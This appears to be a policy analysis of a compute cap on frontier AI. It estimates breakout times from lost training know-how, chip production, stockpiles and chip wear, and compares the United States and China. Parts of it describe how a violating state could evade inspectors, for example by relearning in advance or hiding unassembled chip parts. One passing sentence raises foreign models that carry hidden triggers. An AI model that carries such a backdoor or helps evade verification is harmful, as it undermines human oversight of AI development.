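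Experiments probably depend most on judgement. They take up most of a project's chip time, and a team with good judgement wastes less of it. Even without a pause, good records don't guarantee a smooth training run, as OpenAI's delays with GPT-4.5 showed.

### The evidence from nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*) interviewed dozens of current and retired staff of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the physics was in textbooks, and the laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code. The designers still said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and given up. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

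Most of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own skill, since the need for experienced judgement was an argument against a ban. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of skill, and the history of the bomb supports the view that it mattered. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical problems that looked simple on paper turned out to be hard.

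Countries that tried to copy a finished bomb design also struggled. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, some of whom helped compile a manual from memory, but its copy took five years. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan still took several years to master the part that compresses the core.

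Iraq could buy much of the equipment it needed to build a nuclear bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Wasting Assets* (London Review of Books, 1997), it employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, but they could not learn to use the imported machines quickly enough. An Israeli air strike on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also forced it onto a harder route to bomb material, so lack of skill was not the only obstacle.

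MacKenzie concluded that if all design and production stopped for a couple of generations, re-creating nuclear weapons, especially small, sophisticated ones, would be significantly harder than most people assume. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Both describe a partial loss of know-how, which in MacKenzie's account takes decades.

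The United States lost one piece of this knowledge sooner. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the warheads in 2000, it had kept few records of how to make the material, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

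NNSA allowed two years to relearn how to make Fogbank in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule and about two and a half years after the plant opened. The trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

Lost skill explains only part of that delay. GAO blamed poor management and noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the report as showing that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an NNSA spokesman said the department had not lost its crucial skills. But NNSA had set aside two years for relearning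 in its original plan, and those two years are a better measure of the lost knowledge than the delay.

### What later bomb-makers gained from knowing it was possible

Every country that followed the United States knew that a bomb would work. The table, based on MacKenzie's dates, shows how much time this saved.

| Country | From start of programme to first atomic test | From first atomic to first hydrogen bomb test |
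|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | 5 years | 5 years |
| France | 5 years | 8 years |
| China | about 9 years | 3 years |

None of the later atomic bomb programmes was faster than the American one, though most had fewer resources. Three of the four later hydrogen bomb programmes were faster than the American hydrogen bomb programme. The times to a first atomic test also include making the plutonium or enriched uranium, so they don't show how long the design work took.

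A secret experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, came closer to testing design work alone. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that between 1964 and 1967, three young physicists designed a plutonium bomb using only open literature, in about three person-years. A veteran designer told them it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They listed two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: they knew a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research. But all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and nobody built their bomb. Capable people can apparently reconstruct a design from publications, but much of the Soviet and British teams' trouble came from making the parts.

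Knowing that something is possible helps most when the aim is to repeat it. All the foreign programmes that MacKenzie lists seem to have succeeded at their first atomic test. Livermore's staff could read Los Alamos's files, but the lab had no successful test in its first two and a half years, partly because it chose to try new designs. A violator that wants to rebuild an AI model from before the cap is in the same position as the foreign programmes. If it wants a system that nobody has built, such as one that fully automates AI research, its position is closer to Livermore's in those early years.

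### How fast AI know-how would fade

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. It reports a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 people stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to perhaps 33% of its current rate.

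MIRI labels that figure a gut estimate. If the compute needed for a given capability now falls tenfold a year, as Ho estimated, a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale would be a little over twofold a year. The guess concerns the discovery of new methods, so losing the same 500 people would probably slow a violator less if it only wanted to repeat an old training run.

Some know-how would be lost during a pause as researchers moved to other work and teams broke up. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would speed this up by forbidding anyone to teach, supervise or publish banned research, so few newcomers would learn how to do it. It also cites the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for paying experts to do work a government prefers.

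Some know-how is also specific to the hardware. Engineers write training code for particular chips and networks, and learn how that equipment goes wrong. Both the code and the skill lose value as the chips fail and the software around them changes.

People can also stay confident after their skills have declined. MacKenzie reports that during a pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958, laboratory staff came to trust their computer models more, particularly as senior colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. AI developers under a cap would similarly have no large runs to check their predictions against.

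For a pause of a few years, the influences that preserve know-how look stronger than those that erode it. Large language models are so recent that even veterans have trained them for less than a decade, and most won't retire for a long time. Newcomers can also catch up fast if they hire experienced people. xAI, founded in 2023 with staff from established developers, released Grok 4 two years later.

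Permitted work would keep many skills in use. Scher and colleagues' draft permits research on specific applications, and engineers would still operate large groups of chips and train small models. They could not practise moving from small training runs to very large ones unless a government deliberately kept a team ready for it.

AI know-how is also far more public than nuclear weapons know-how. Gibson (2026) explains in *Transforming learning* that Los Alamos cannot teach the specifics of nuclear weapons outside a secure environment. Universities teach machine learning openly, and companies such as DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of their methods.

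The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that AI models can explain a training method, write the code for it and adapt old code to new chips. When a model takes over part of the research, some of the know-how moves from people into the written record of its work and into its weights, so less is lost when researchers retire. People at Google were still involved in most code changes in late 2026, so much of the judgement probably remains human. Even so, if a cap leaves the best models in use, every violator can still learn from them.

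### Relearning measured in months

Suppose a violator with a million H100-equivalents decides, after a five-year pause, to train a model on the scale of Astra. The middle estimate was that this would take six months if no skill had been lost. The table adds the time spent relearning in two cases. The figure for a failed run comes from the earlier estimate of the main run's length, and the other figures are invented.

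| Cause of delay | Little lost (months) | Much lost (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassembling a team | 0.5 | 2 |
| Getting old code to work | 0 | 1 |
| Extra experiments | 0.5 | 2 |
| One failed main run | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total delay | 1 | 6.5 |
| Breakout time | 7 | 12.5 |

In the earlier example, governments needed 6.5 months to respond if they decided quickly and 12 if they decided slowly, so both would be too late for a six-month breakout. If relearning delayed the breakout by one month, the quick governments would have enough time. A delay of 6.5 months would be just enough for the slow ones.

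The violator could undo much of this by relearning before anyone noticed. Reassembling its team, repairing its code and running the extra experiments would account for five of the 12.5 months' work, and it could do all three without breaking the cap. The remaining 7.5 months would again be too short for the slow governments. Inspectors would therefore need to watch people as well as chips. MIRI, which thinks the critical researchers are few enough to track, suggests placing auditors inside the companies that used to do frontier research.

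Lost skill would hurt a hidden project more than an open one, because a hidden project has fewer chips to redo failed work. If its main training run fails, a project with a million chips loses 1.5 months, while one with 100,000 loses about 15 months.

### A supervised project to track a secret one

The supervised "shadow" project that MIRI discusses has a nuclear precedent in the Livermore experiment. Its organisers gave the physicists only what a small country could have obtained and cut them off from the rest of the laboratory. They required all communication with the supervising committee to be in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

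The main objection is that such a project would preserve and add to the knowledge that a pause is supposed to let fade. Its staff might become the most experienced AI trainers in the world, and their governments could recall them as soon as the agreement collapsed. One of the Livermore physicists later made a career in weapons development. A leak could also give new methods to the secret project that the inspectors were trying to track.

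The Livermore physicists were working on a problem that their laboratory had already solved, but an AI project that tracked a violator's possible progress would eventually have to build something more capable than any existing model. MIRI's researcher sometimes thinks of this as chasing a ghost off a cliff, and at other times as ordinary security practice, like hiring people to attack a company's own systems. The researcher adds that if international authorities could supervise such work safely, a complete halt would probably be unnecessary.

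A narrower project would carry less risk. Inspectors could give the written records and a fixed number of chips to people who had never trained a frontier model, time how long they took to rebuild a model from before the cap, and then delete the model. This would still train a new team and require an exemption from the cap, but it would measure relearning time without a search for new methods. It would not show how far a secret project might have advanced beyond the old models, and learning that is the main reason to want the full version.

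## How fast chip production could be expanded

New production makes no difference at first to a party that already has plenty of chips. A million H100-equivalents can perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, whereas a new chip takes months to make. In its analysis of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip. But a party with only 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years for the same run, so its breakout time depends almost entirely on how soon it could get more.

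### From design to server

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging, followed by assembly into servers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most advanced AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. A violator trying to expand production quickly could skip the design step by making more of an existing chip.

Fabrication prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which the manufacturer then cuts into small pieces called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies (DRAM), supplies them with data. Packaging joins the logic and the HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The usual process is CoWoS, which belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

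The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's data on chip components. The last column counts back from the sale of the finished chip.

| Step | Main producers | Capacity or sales | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, with about 90% | 1.1 million wafers in the last quarter of 2025 | Wafer finished 10 weeks before sale |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Joined to the logic from 8 weeks before sale |
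| Packaging | TSMC | 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | Starts 8 weeks before sale |

These estimates cover only the production of finished chips. Companies such as Supermicro then build the chips into servers, which also need networking, cooling and power. Installing the servers takes additional time, about three months for the first building at Abilene.

### Why the slowest step sets the pace

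Every finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output:

finished chips = the smallest of (logic, memory, packaging)

Suppose a country can make enough logic each month for 120,000 chips, enough memory for 100,000 and enough packaging for 110,000. These figures are invented.

| | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
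| Logic doubles | 240 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Logic and memory double | 240 | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| All three double | 240 | 200 | 220 | 200 |

Doubling the production of logic dies alone adds no finished chips, but it leaves 140,000 unused sets of dies every month, which the country could store until it found more memory.

The scarcest input to AI chip production has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, with advanced logic likely to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but buyers outside AI had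 little HBM or packaging to give up.

Memory was still scarce in 2026. In April, Samsung warned of significant shortages through at least 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung and SK Hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*). In October, SK Hynix said the shortage could last through 2030. It had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term contracts (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Memory makers profit when customers fear a shortage, but they are also spending heavily to end the current one. SK Hynix planned to invest at least $30 billion in capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. Wang (2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*) attributes supply's slow response partly to increasingly complex manufacturing.

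A government that violated a cap might not face today's memory shortage, because the cap would reduce demand for AI chips and free some memory, and the government could seize supplies meant for phones and computers. It would still have to convert ordinary memory production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

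The violator could also put less memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, which is itself short of memory, is considering versions of a future chip with as little as 192 gigabytes, although early reports said the chip would have a terabyte. In the example above, halving the memory per chip would raise the memory limit to 200,000 chips a month, but packaging would still limit output to 110,000. Chips with less memory can spend more time waiting for data, so useful computing would increase by less than the number of chips.

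### Four starting points

**Factories already in operation** can expand AI chip production fastest. If a factory makes advanced logic for phones, its owner can use those wafers for AI chips instead, and the first chips could be ready in about five months. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Decoder. That is 12% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. SemiAnalysis projects that AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which leaves less to switch. Switching all the remaining wafers would increase AI's supply of them by about two-thirds in 2026 but only a sixth in 2027.

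Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have less existing capacity that could be switched to AI chips, so expanding them requires new equipment. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000, but it had willing customers and could buy machines freely. In mid-2026, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to be delivered, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A large increase in finished chips would therefore probably take about a year, even with every factory running.

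**Idle factories** kept in working order would need time to restart and test their machines before the five months of production begin. A newly opened factory is a rough comparison, since it has its building and first machines but has not reached full output. SK Hynix opened M15X, an HBM factory, after two years of construction and planned full-scale production for the following year, according to Wccftech's *Here's what one of the largest DRAM suppliers has to say*. A year is a reasonable guess for an idle factory too, but it could be too long if the staff have stayed and practised, or too short if machines have deteriorated.

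A closed chip factory whose staff have left would need to replace missing equipment and train new people. According to *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), new packaging plants take three years to reach full output. The American weapons programme allowed two years to relearn how to make Fogbank. Neither case matches a closed chip factory exactly, but together they suggest that restarting one would take two to three years.

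Building chip production from nothing would take about three years if the violator can buy the machines, judging by M15X, which took two years to build and another year to reach full production. If the violator must also invent the machines, the estimate is much less certain. The hardest machines to replace use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, despite strong motives and large investments. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding a dismantled industry would take a decade or more, which is plausible for a country that must invent its own machines.

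However, a violator would not need many EUV machines. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, says that ASML makes about 70 a year and that 3.5 of them can support a gigawatt of AI chips. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, also makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, though they have only about half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Rubin.

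The next table shows how these delays would affect a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 950,000 chip-months at the speed assumed earlier. The estimates are for a violator that gets no new chips during the delay and 100,000 H100-equivalents a month afterwards. That rate is somewhat more than Huawei's estimated output in 2026 and about 5% of Nvidia's.

| Factories at the start | Delay | Run time with 10,000 existing chips | Run time with 100,000 existing chips |
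|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Idle | 1 year | 16 months | 9.5 months |
| Closed | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 9.5 months |
| None, machines for sale | 3 years | 3.3 years | 9.5 months |
| None, no machines | 10 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If the violator already has 100,000 chips, new production helps only if the factories are still running. Otherwise, the existing chips finish the work before new production starts. With 10,000 chips, the time needed varies by years depending on the state of the factories. In the last row, even 10,000 chips finish before new production starts, if the chips last that long. The real times would be longer because output rises gradually and the violator must also install the chips and run experiments.

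### Parts in storage

A party can shorten these delays by storing finished parts. Inspectors who count only complete chips would miss these parts, and assembling them takes about eight weeks instead of five months if packaging capacity is available.

Huawei built up a reserve of chip components before and after the United States restricted its supplies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought wafers through Sophgo, another company. China also acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung.

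Countries could stockpile memory before a cap on chips takes effect, as Chinese buyers did before the American export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The American government announced those controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates. According to IFP, the plans had leaked nearly six months before the announcement, giving Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply. A cap on chips would take longer to negotiate than an export rule, and every party would know it was coming.

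Huawei's 910C chip uses two logic dies and eight stacks of this memory, so the reserve held enough dies for 1.45 million chips and enough memory for about 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of chips fail in packaging, and its totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 H100s. At those rates, Huawei could have turned the parts into roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the million-chip stock that completes the run in a month. Huawei never had a hidden stock of that size at one time, because it used dies for 910B and 910C chips as they arrived, and Epoch AI assumes that some of the memory went to other Chinese companies. But an inventory that counted only finished chips could have been wrong by several hundred thousand.

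### China's own output

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They thought that Huawei's logic suppliers could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million AI chips that year without more foreign HBM.

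Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship.

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was about right, but it did not account for Huawei designing a chip around a slower kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading language models. A real bottleneck can therefore limit output less than analysts expect. The smuggling figures are highly speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

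The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s on paper, and probably fewer in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, it produces 12 to 18 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is much less reliable than the 2026 estimate because it depends on a very large expansion of Chinese memory production and on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. If the figure were right, Huawei could add a million H100-equivalents in a month or less, and a breakout estimate based on its 2026 output would be badly out of date.

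### How a stock wears out

If production stops, a stock of chips shrinks as they fail. Repeated heating and cooling strains the connections between a chip, its memory and its circuit board. Owners can replace a broken fan or power supply, and they can take working parts from dead servers, but they cannot easily repair a failed chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year, the share left after *n* years is:

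(1 − *f*)^*n*

The data on *f* are poor, and the lifetime of about five years mentioned earlier came from a reader's memory. If half of the chips fail within five years, the annual failure rate is about 13%. The table shows how long the surviving chips from a million H100-equivalents would take to perform 10^27 FLOP at that failure rate, and at a lower and a higher one.

| Annual failure rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
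|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 days | 48 days | 62 days |
| 13% | 58 days | 117 days | 234 days |
| 25% | 122 days | 17 months | 6 years |

A constant failure rate is a simplification, since old equipment often fails faster. Chips in storage probably last longer than chips in use, so a party could keep part of its stock unplugged as a reserve.

Chip wear alone would not protect an agreement if training methods kept improving. More than 37% of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out even Gundlach's low estimate of 1.6-fold progress a year. Wear matters more if the cap also slows the search for better methods.

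If owners were allowed to replace failed chips, wear would no longer shrink the world's stock, and some factories would keep running. At a 13% annual failure rate, replacing losses from the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents would take about 430,000 new ones a month. A government that seized that output would have another million in less than two and a half months.

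## Differences between the United States and China

A compute cap would mainly bind the United States and China, which differ widely in how many chips they have and how quickly they could use them. The same cap could therefore leave one country much closer than the other to training a forbidden model.

### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Using the same data, the Taiwanese news site yam News reported that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

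Other estimates vary with what they count. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national ratio at about 9 to 1, but the ratio between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. The writer Dan Wang gives a national ratio of roughly 7 to 1 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese estimate with a much smaller gap, from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put the American share at 46% and the Chinese at 21%. Wu was speaking of computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers of little use for training large models.

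If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, Epoch AI's figures for each country's share imply about 29 million in the United States and 4 million in China. Uncertainty about the world total alone widens these to 22–33 million for the United States and 3–4.5 million for China. The figure of 4 million for China may be a little high. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output adds only about 900,000, so imports and other Chinese chipmakers would have to supply the rest.

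Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rented chips would add little to an open breakout because the host country could cut off access within hours.

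### Power, construction, people and the right to take chips

China has less access to new chips than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap in total AI investment is smaller, with China at 15 to 20% of the American level, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. American companies also face chip shortages, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on their expansion.

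Electricity is one of China's strengths, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the AI competition between the two countries, describes China's supply as abundant and cheap. But Chinese chips need more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Abilene site in Texas needs 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At those rates, China's 4 million H100-equivalents would need about 8 gigawatts, and America's 29 million would need about 23. A country that can add power plants quickly could still connect stored chips sooner than one that has to wait for grid power.

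Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", and China might well build data centres faster. The Horinger site isn't evidence of this, however. Epoch AI projects that it will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while SpaceXAI had 278,000 running in Memphis within eight months of clearing the land. This is probably because Huawei is short of chips rather than buildings. If so, China's construction speed would matter more under a cap that left both countries with chips in storage.

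Both countries have plenty of researchers. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three-quarters of them worked for employers in the two countries. Many Chinese researchers work in America, where they get higher pay and more compute. An American government project might lose some of them, either because it refused them security clearance or because they wouldn't work on it.

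In 2025, AI Futures Project argued that even a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress only 25-fold, because experiments still need chips. But if every doubling of labour brings the same proportional gain in that model, four times as much talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack estimates the same gain from the leading American developer's 3.5-fold advantage in chips.

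The American and Chinese governments both have legal ways to take control of private chips. The American president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, though they could go to court over an order to surrender whole data centres. China's 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has declared a mobilisation. The two countries probably differ more in practice than in law, because the Communist Party can pressure companies without invoking any law, and those companies have little chance of resisting in court.

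CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this kind of central direction matters more than total national compute, since China needs only enough concentrated compute for one developer to keep up. China's current five-year plan also includes a network to link computing centres across the country. The network would help officials find and assign chips, but connections between distant sites may be too slow for a single large training run.

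### Two breakout times from one formula

Take a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra as the endpoint for both countries. Its final run needs about 0.95 million chip-months, and the whole project about 4.1 million if that run uses 23% of the chip time. The earlier middle case also allowed 2.5 months for connecting the chips and for post-training and testing:

breakout time = 2.5 months + (4.1 million chip-months ÷ number of chips)

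The last row of the table is the roughest estimate. It assumes that OpenAI's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as the world's did, and applies Parrack's ratio to get a figure for the leading Chinese developer.

| Chips in the project | United States | Time (months) | China | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole national stock | 29 million | 2.6 | 4 million | 3.5 |
| A tenth of the stock | 2.9 million | 3.9 | 400,000 | 12.8 |
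| Leading developer's stock | 4.5 million | 3.4 | 1.3 million | 5.7 |

If each country uses all its chips, America's sevenfold advantage saves less than a month, because connecting and testing take most of the time in both countries. Errors in the national totals would also make little difference to the time needed. With 3 million chips instead of 4 million, China would need 3.9 months.

The American advantage is much larger for more demanding endpoints. A model that needs ten times as much compute takes the United States 3.9 months and China 12.8 months, even if both use all their compute. The advantage is also larger if the endpoint depends on new research. Parrack estimates that the leading American developer does such research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally capable.

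China could finish first if it pooled its chips and the United States did not. If the leading American developer keeps half of its 4.5 million chips serving customers, it needs 4.3 months, nearly a month longer than China with its whole stock. But Huawei's software is immature, and if Chinese chips do only half the useful work expected from their rated speed, China needs 4.6 months and loses its lead.

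Fast construction could have a similar effect. Suppose a cap leaves each country with a million chips in storage and no data centre to put them in, and that building one takes a hypothetical 8 months in China and 12 in the United States. Including the training run and 1.5 months for post-training and testing, China needs 13.6 months and the United States 17.6. If Chinese chips again do half as much useful work, China needs 17.8 months, about as long as the United States. How well Chinese chips perform in large training runs therefore matters more to these comparisons than the exact size of China's stock.

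A sneakout depends on how many chips each side can hide, so the national totals say little about who would win that race.

### Three rules that all sound equal

Negotiators could allow each country the same number of chips, make each give up the same percentage, or aim for the same breakout time. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the stocks above, assuming that Chinese chips do half as much useful work as American ones.

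| Rule | US chips | Chinese chips | US breakout (months) | Chinese breakout (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29 million | 4 million | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Same limit, 1 million each | 1 million | 1 million | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Same cut, 90% each | 2.9 million | 400,000 | 3.9 | 23.2 |
| Same breakout time, 12 months | 435,000 | 870,000 | 12 | 12 |

**Cutting both countries' chips by the same percentage** favours the United States. The chip ratio stays at 7 to 1, but the gap between the two breakout times grows from 2 months to 19. The United States could still leave the agreement and complete a breakout in under four months, while China would have given up most of its ability to respond with its own.

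Setting the same chip limit for both countries favors China. The United States gives up 28 million chips and China 3 million, which eliminates the American lead in chip numbers. In this example, China still takes four months longer to break out, but that difference would vanish if its software caught up.

**The same breakout time** for both countries would mean giving more chips to whichever is slower at everything else. Here China gets twice as many as the United States, which would be hard to defend in Congress. The rule also gives each side a reason to look less capable than it is. If China fixed its software after signing, its breakout time would drop from 12 months to about 7 without any new chips. Better American models or researchers would lower the American limit further.

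### Should an agreement make the two countries more equal?

The deal proposed in *AI 2040* would greatly narrow the gap in AI between the United States and China. *AI 2040* projects that the United States will have 80% of the world's compute and China 8% just before the deal. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of active compute, meaning chips in use rather than in storage, and China would have 20%. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that China would then be in a much stronger position to win a race if the deal failed.

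Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a 10-to-1 lead in compute would make an American intelligence explosion about five times as fast as a Chinese one, while the 2040 split would make it only about one and a half times as fast. Publishing algorithms would also remove any American lead in them, which this calculation leaves out.

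Under AI Futures Project's plan, each country would put its active data centres where the other could destroy them and keep a separate reserve of chips in storage. The reserves would be split in the same ratio as the two countries' chips before the deal, so if each side destroyed the other's active chips, the American lead would return to 10 to 1. This would give the Chinese government a reason to comply if it wanted to keep its gains from the deal.

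Davidson doubts that this would work. After the destruction, China would still know the published algorithms and would probably have caught up in chip technology. The threat is also weaker against the United States. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between destroying the data centres, which would return it to a tenth of American compute, and joining the race with more than half. China might prefer to race, and the United States would know that.

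The argument for levelling is that China has to want the agreement. Astral Codex Ten explains that Chinese consent is plausible in the scenario partly because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A deal that froze the 10-to-1 ratio would require China to accept permanent inferiority and open its data centres to American inspectors. China might still sign if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared American dominance, but relying on that would be risky.

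Davidson would prefer to limit the number of chips at first and let AI improve through better software. This would preserve more of the existing balance and leave fewer chips available for a race if the deal failed, but software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson does not consider the worry about China decisive, and thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

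Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead before holding safety talks, which it argues go best from a stronger position. It says tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Parrack thinks the American lead in compute is already large enough for the United States to slow its research without falling behind. Both strategies protect the United States if talks fail, but neither gives China much reason to accept a binding cap. A larger lead might make China more eager for a deal that ended the race, but it would also make the United States less willing to offer equal terms.

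### What each side fears

Anthropic's paper sets out the main American fears. If China led in AI, the Communist Party could automate surveillance and repression, strengthen its armed forces and be the first to use models that find security flaws in other countries' infrastructure. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls on them, but these fears are common in Washington. In Davidson's worst case, a decisive Chinese advantage would lead to a single global dictator.

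Chinese fears centre on dependence on foreign technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China may worry that suppliers could cut off foreign technology in a crisis, and that foreign models could carry hidden triggers or a foreign worldview. China blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the advanced American chips that the United States had recently allowed it to buy. The November rule will have confirmed the worry about being cut off. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American restrictions and rivals are together closing off methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

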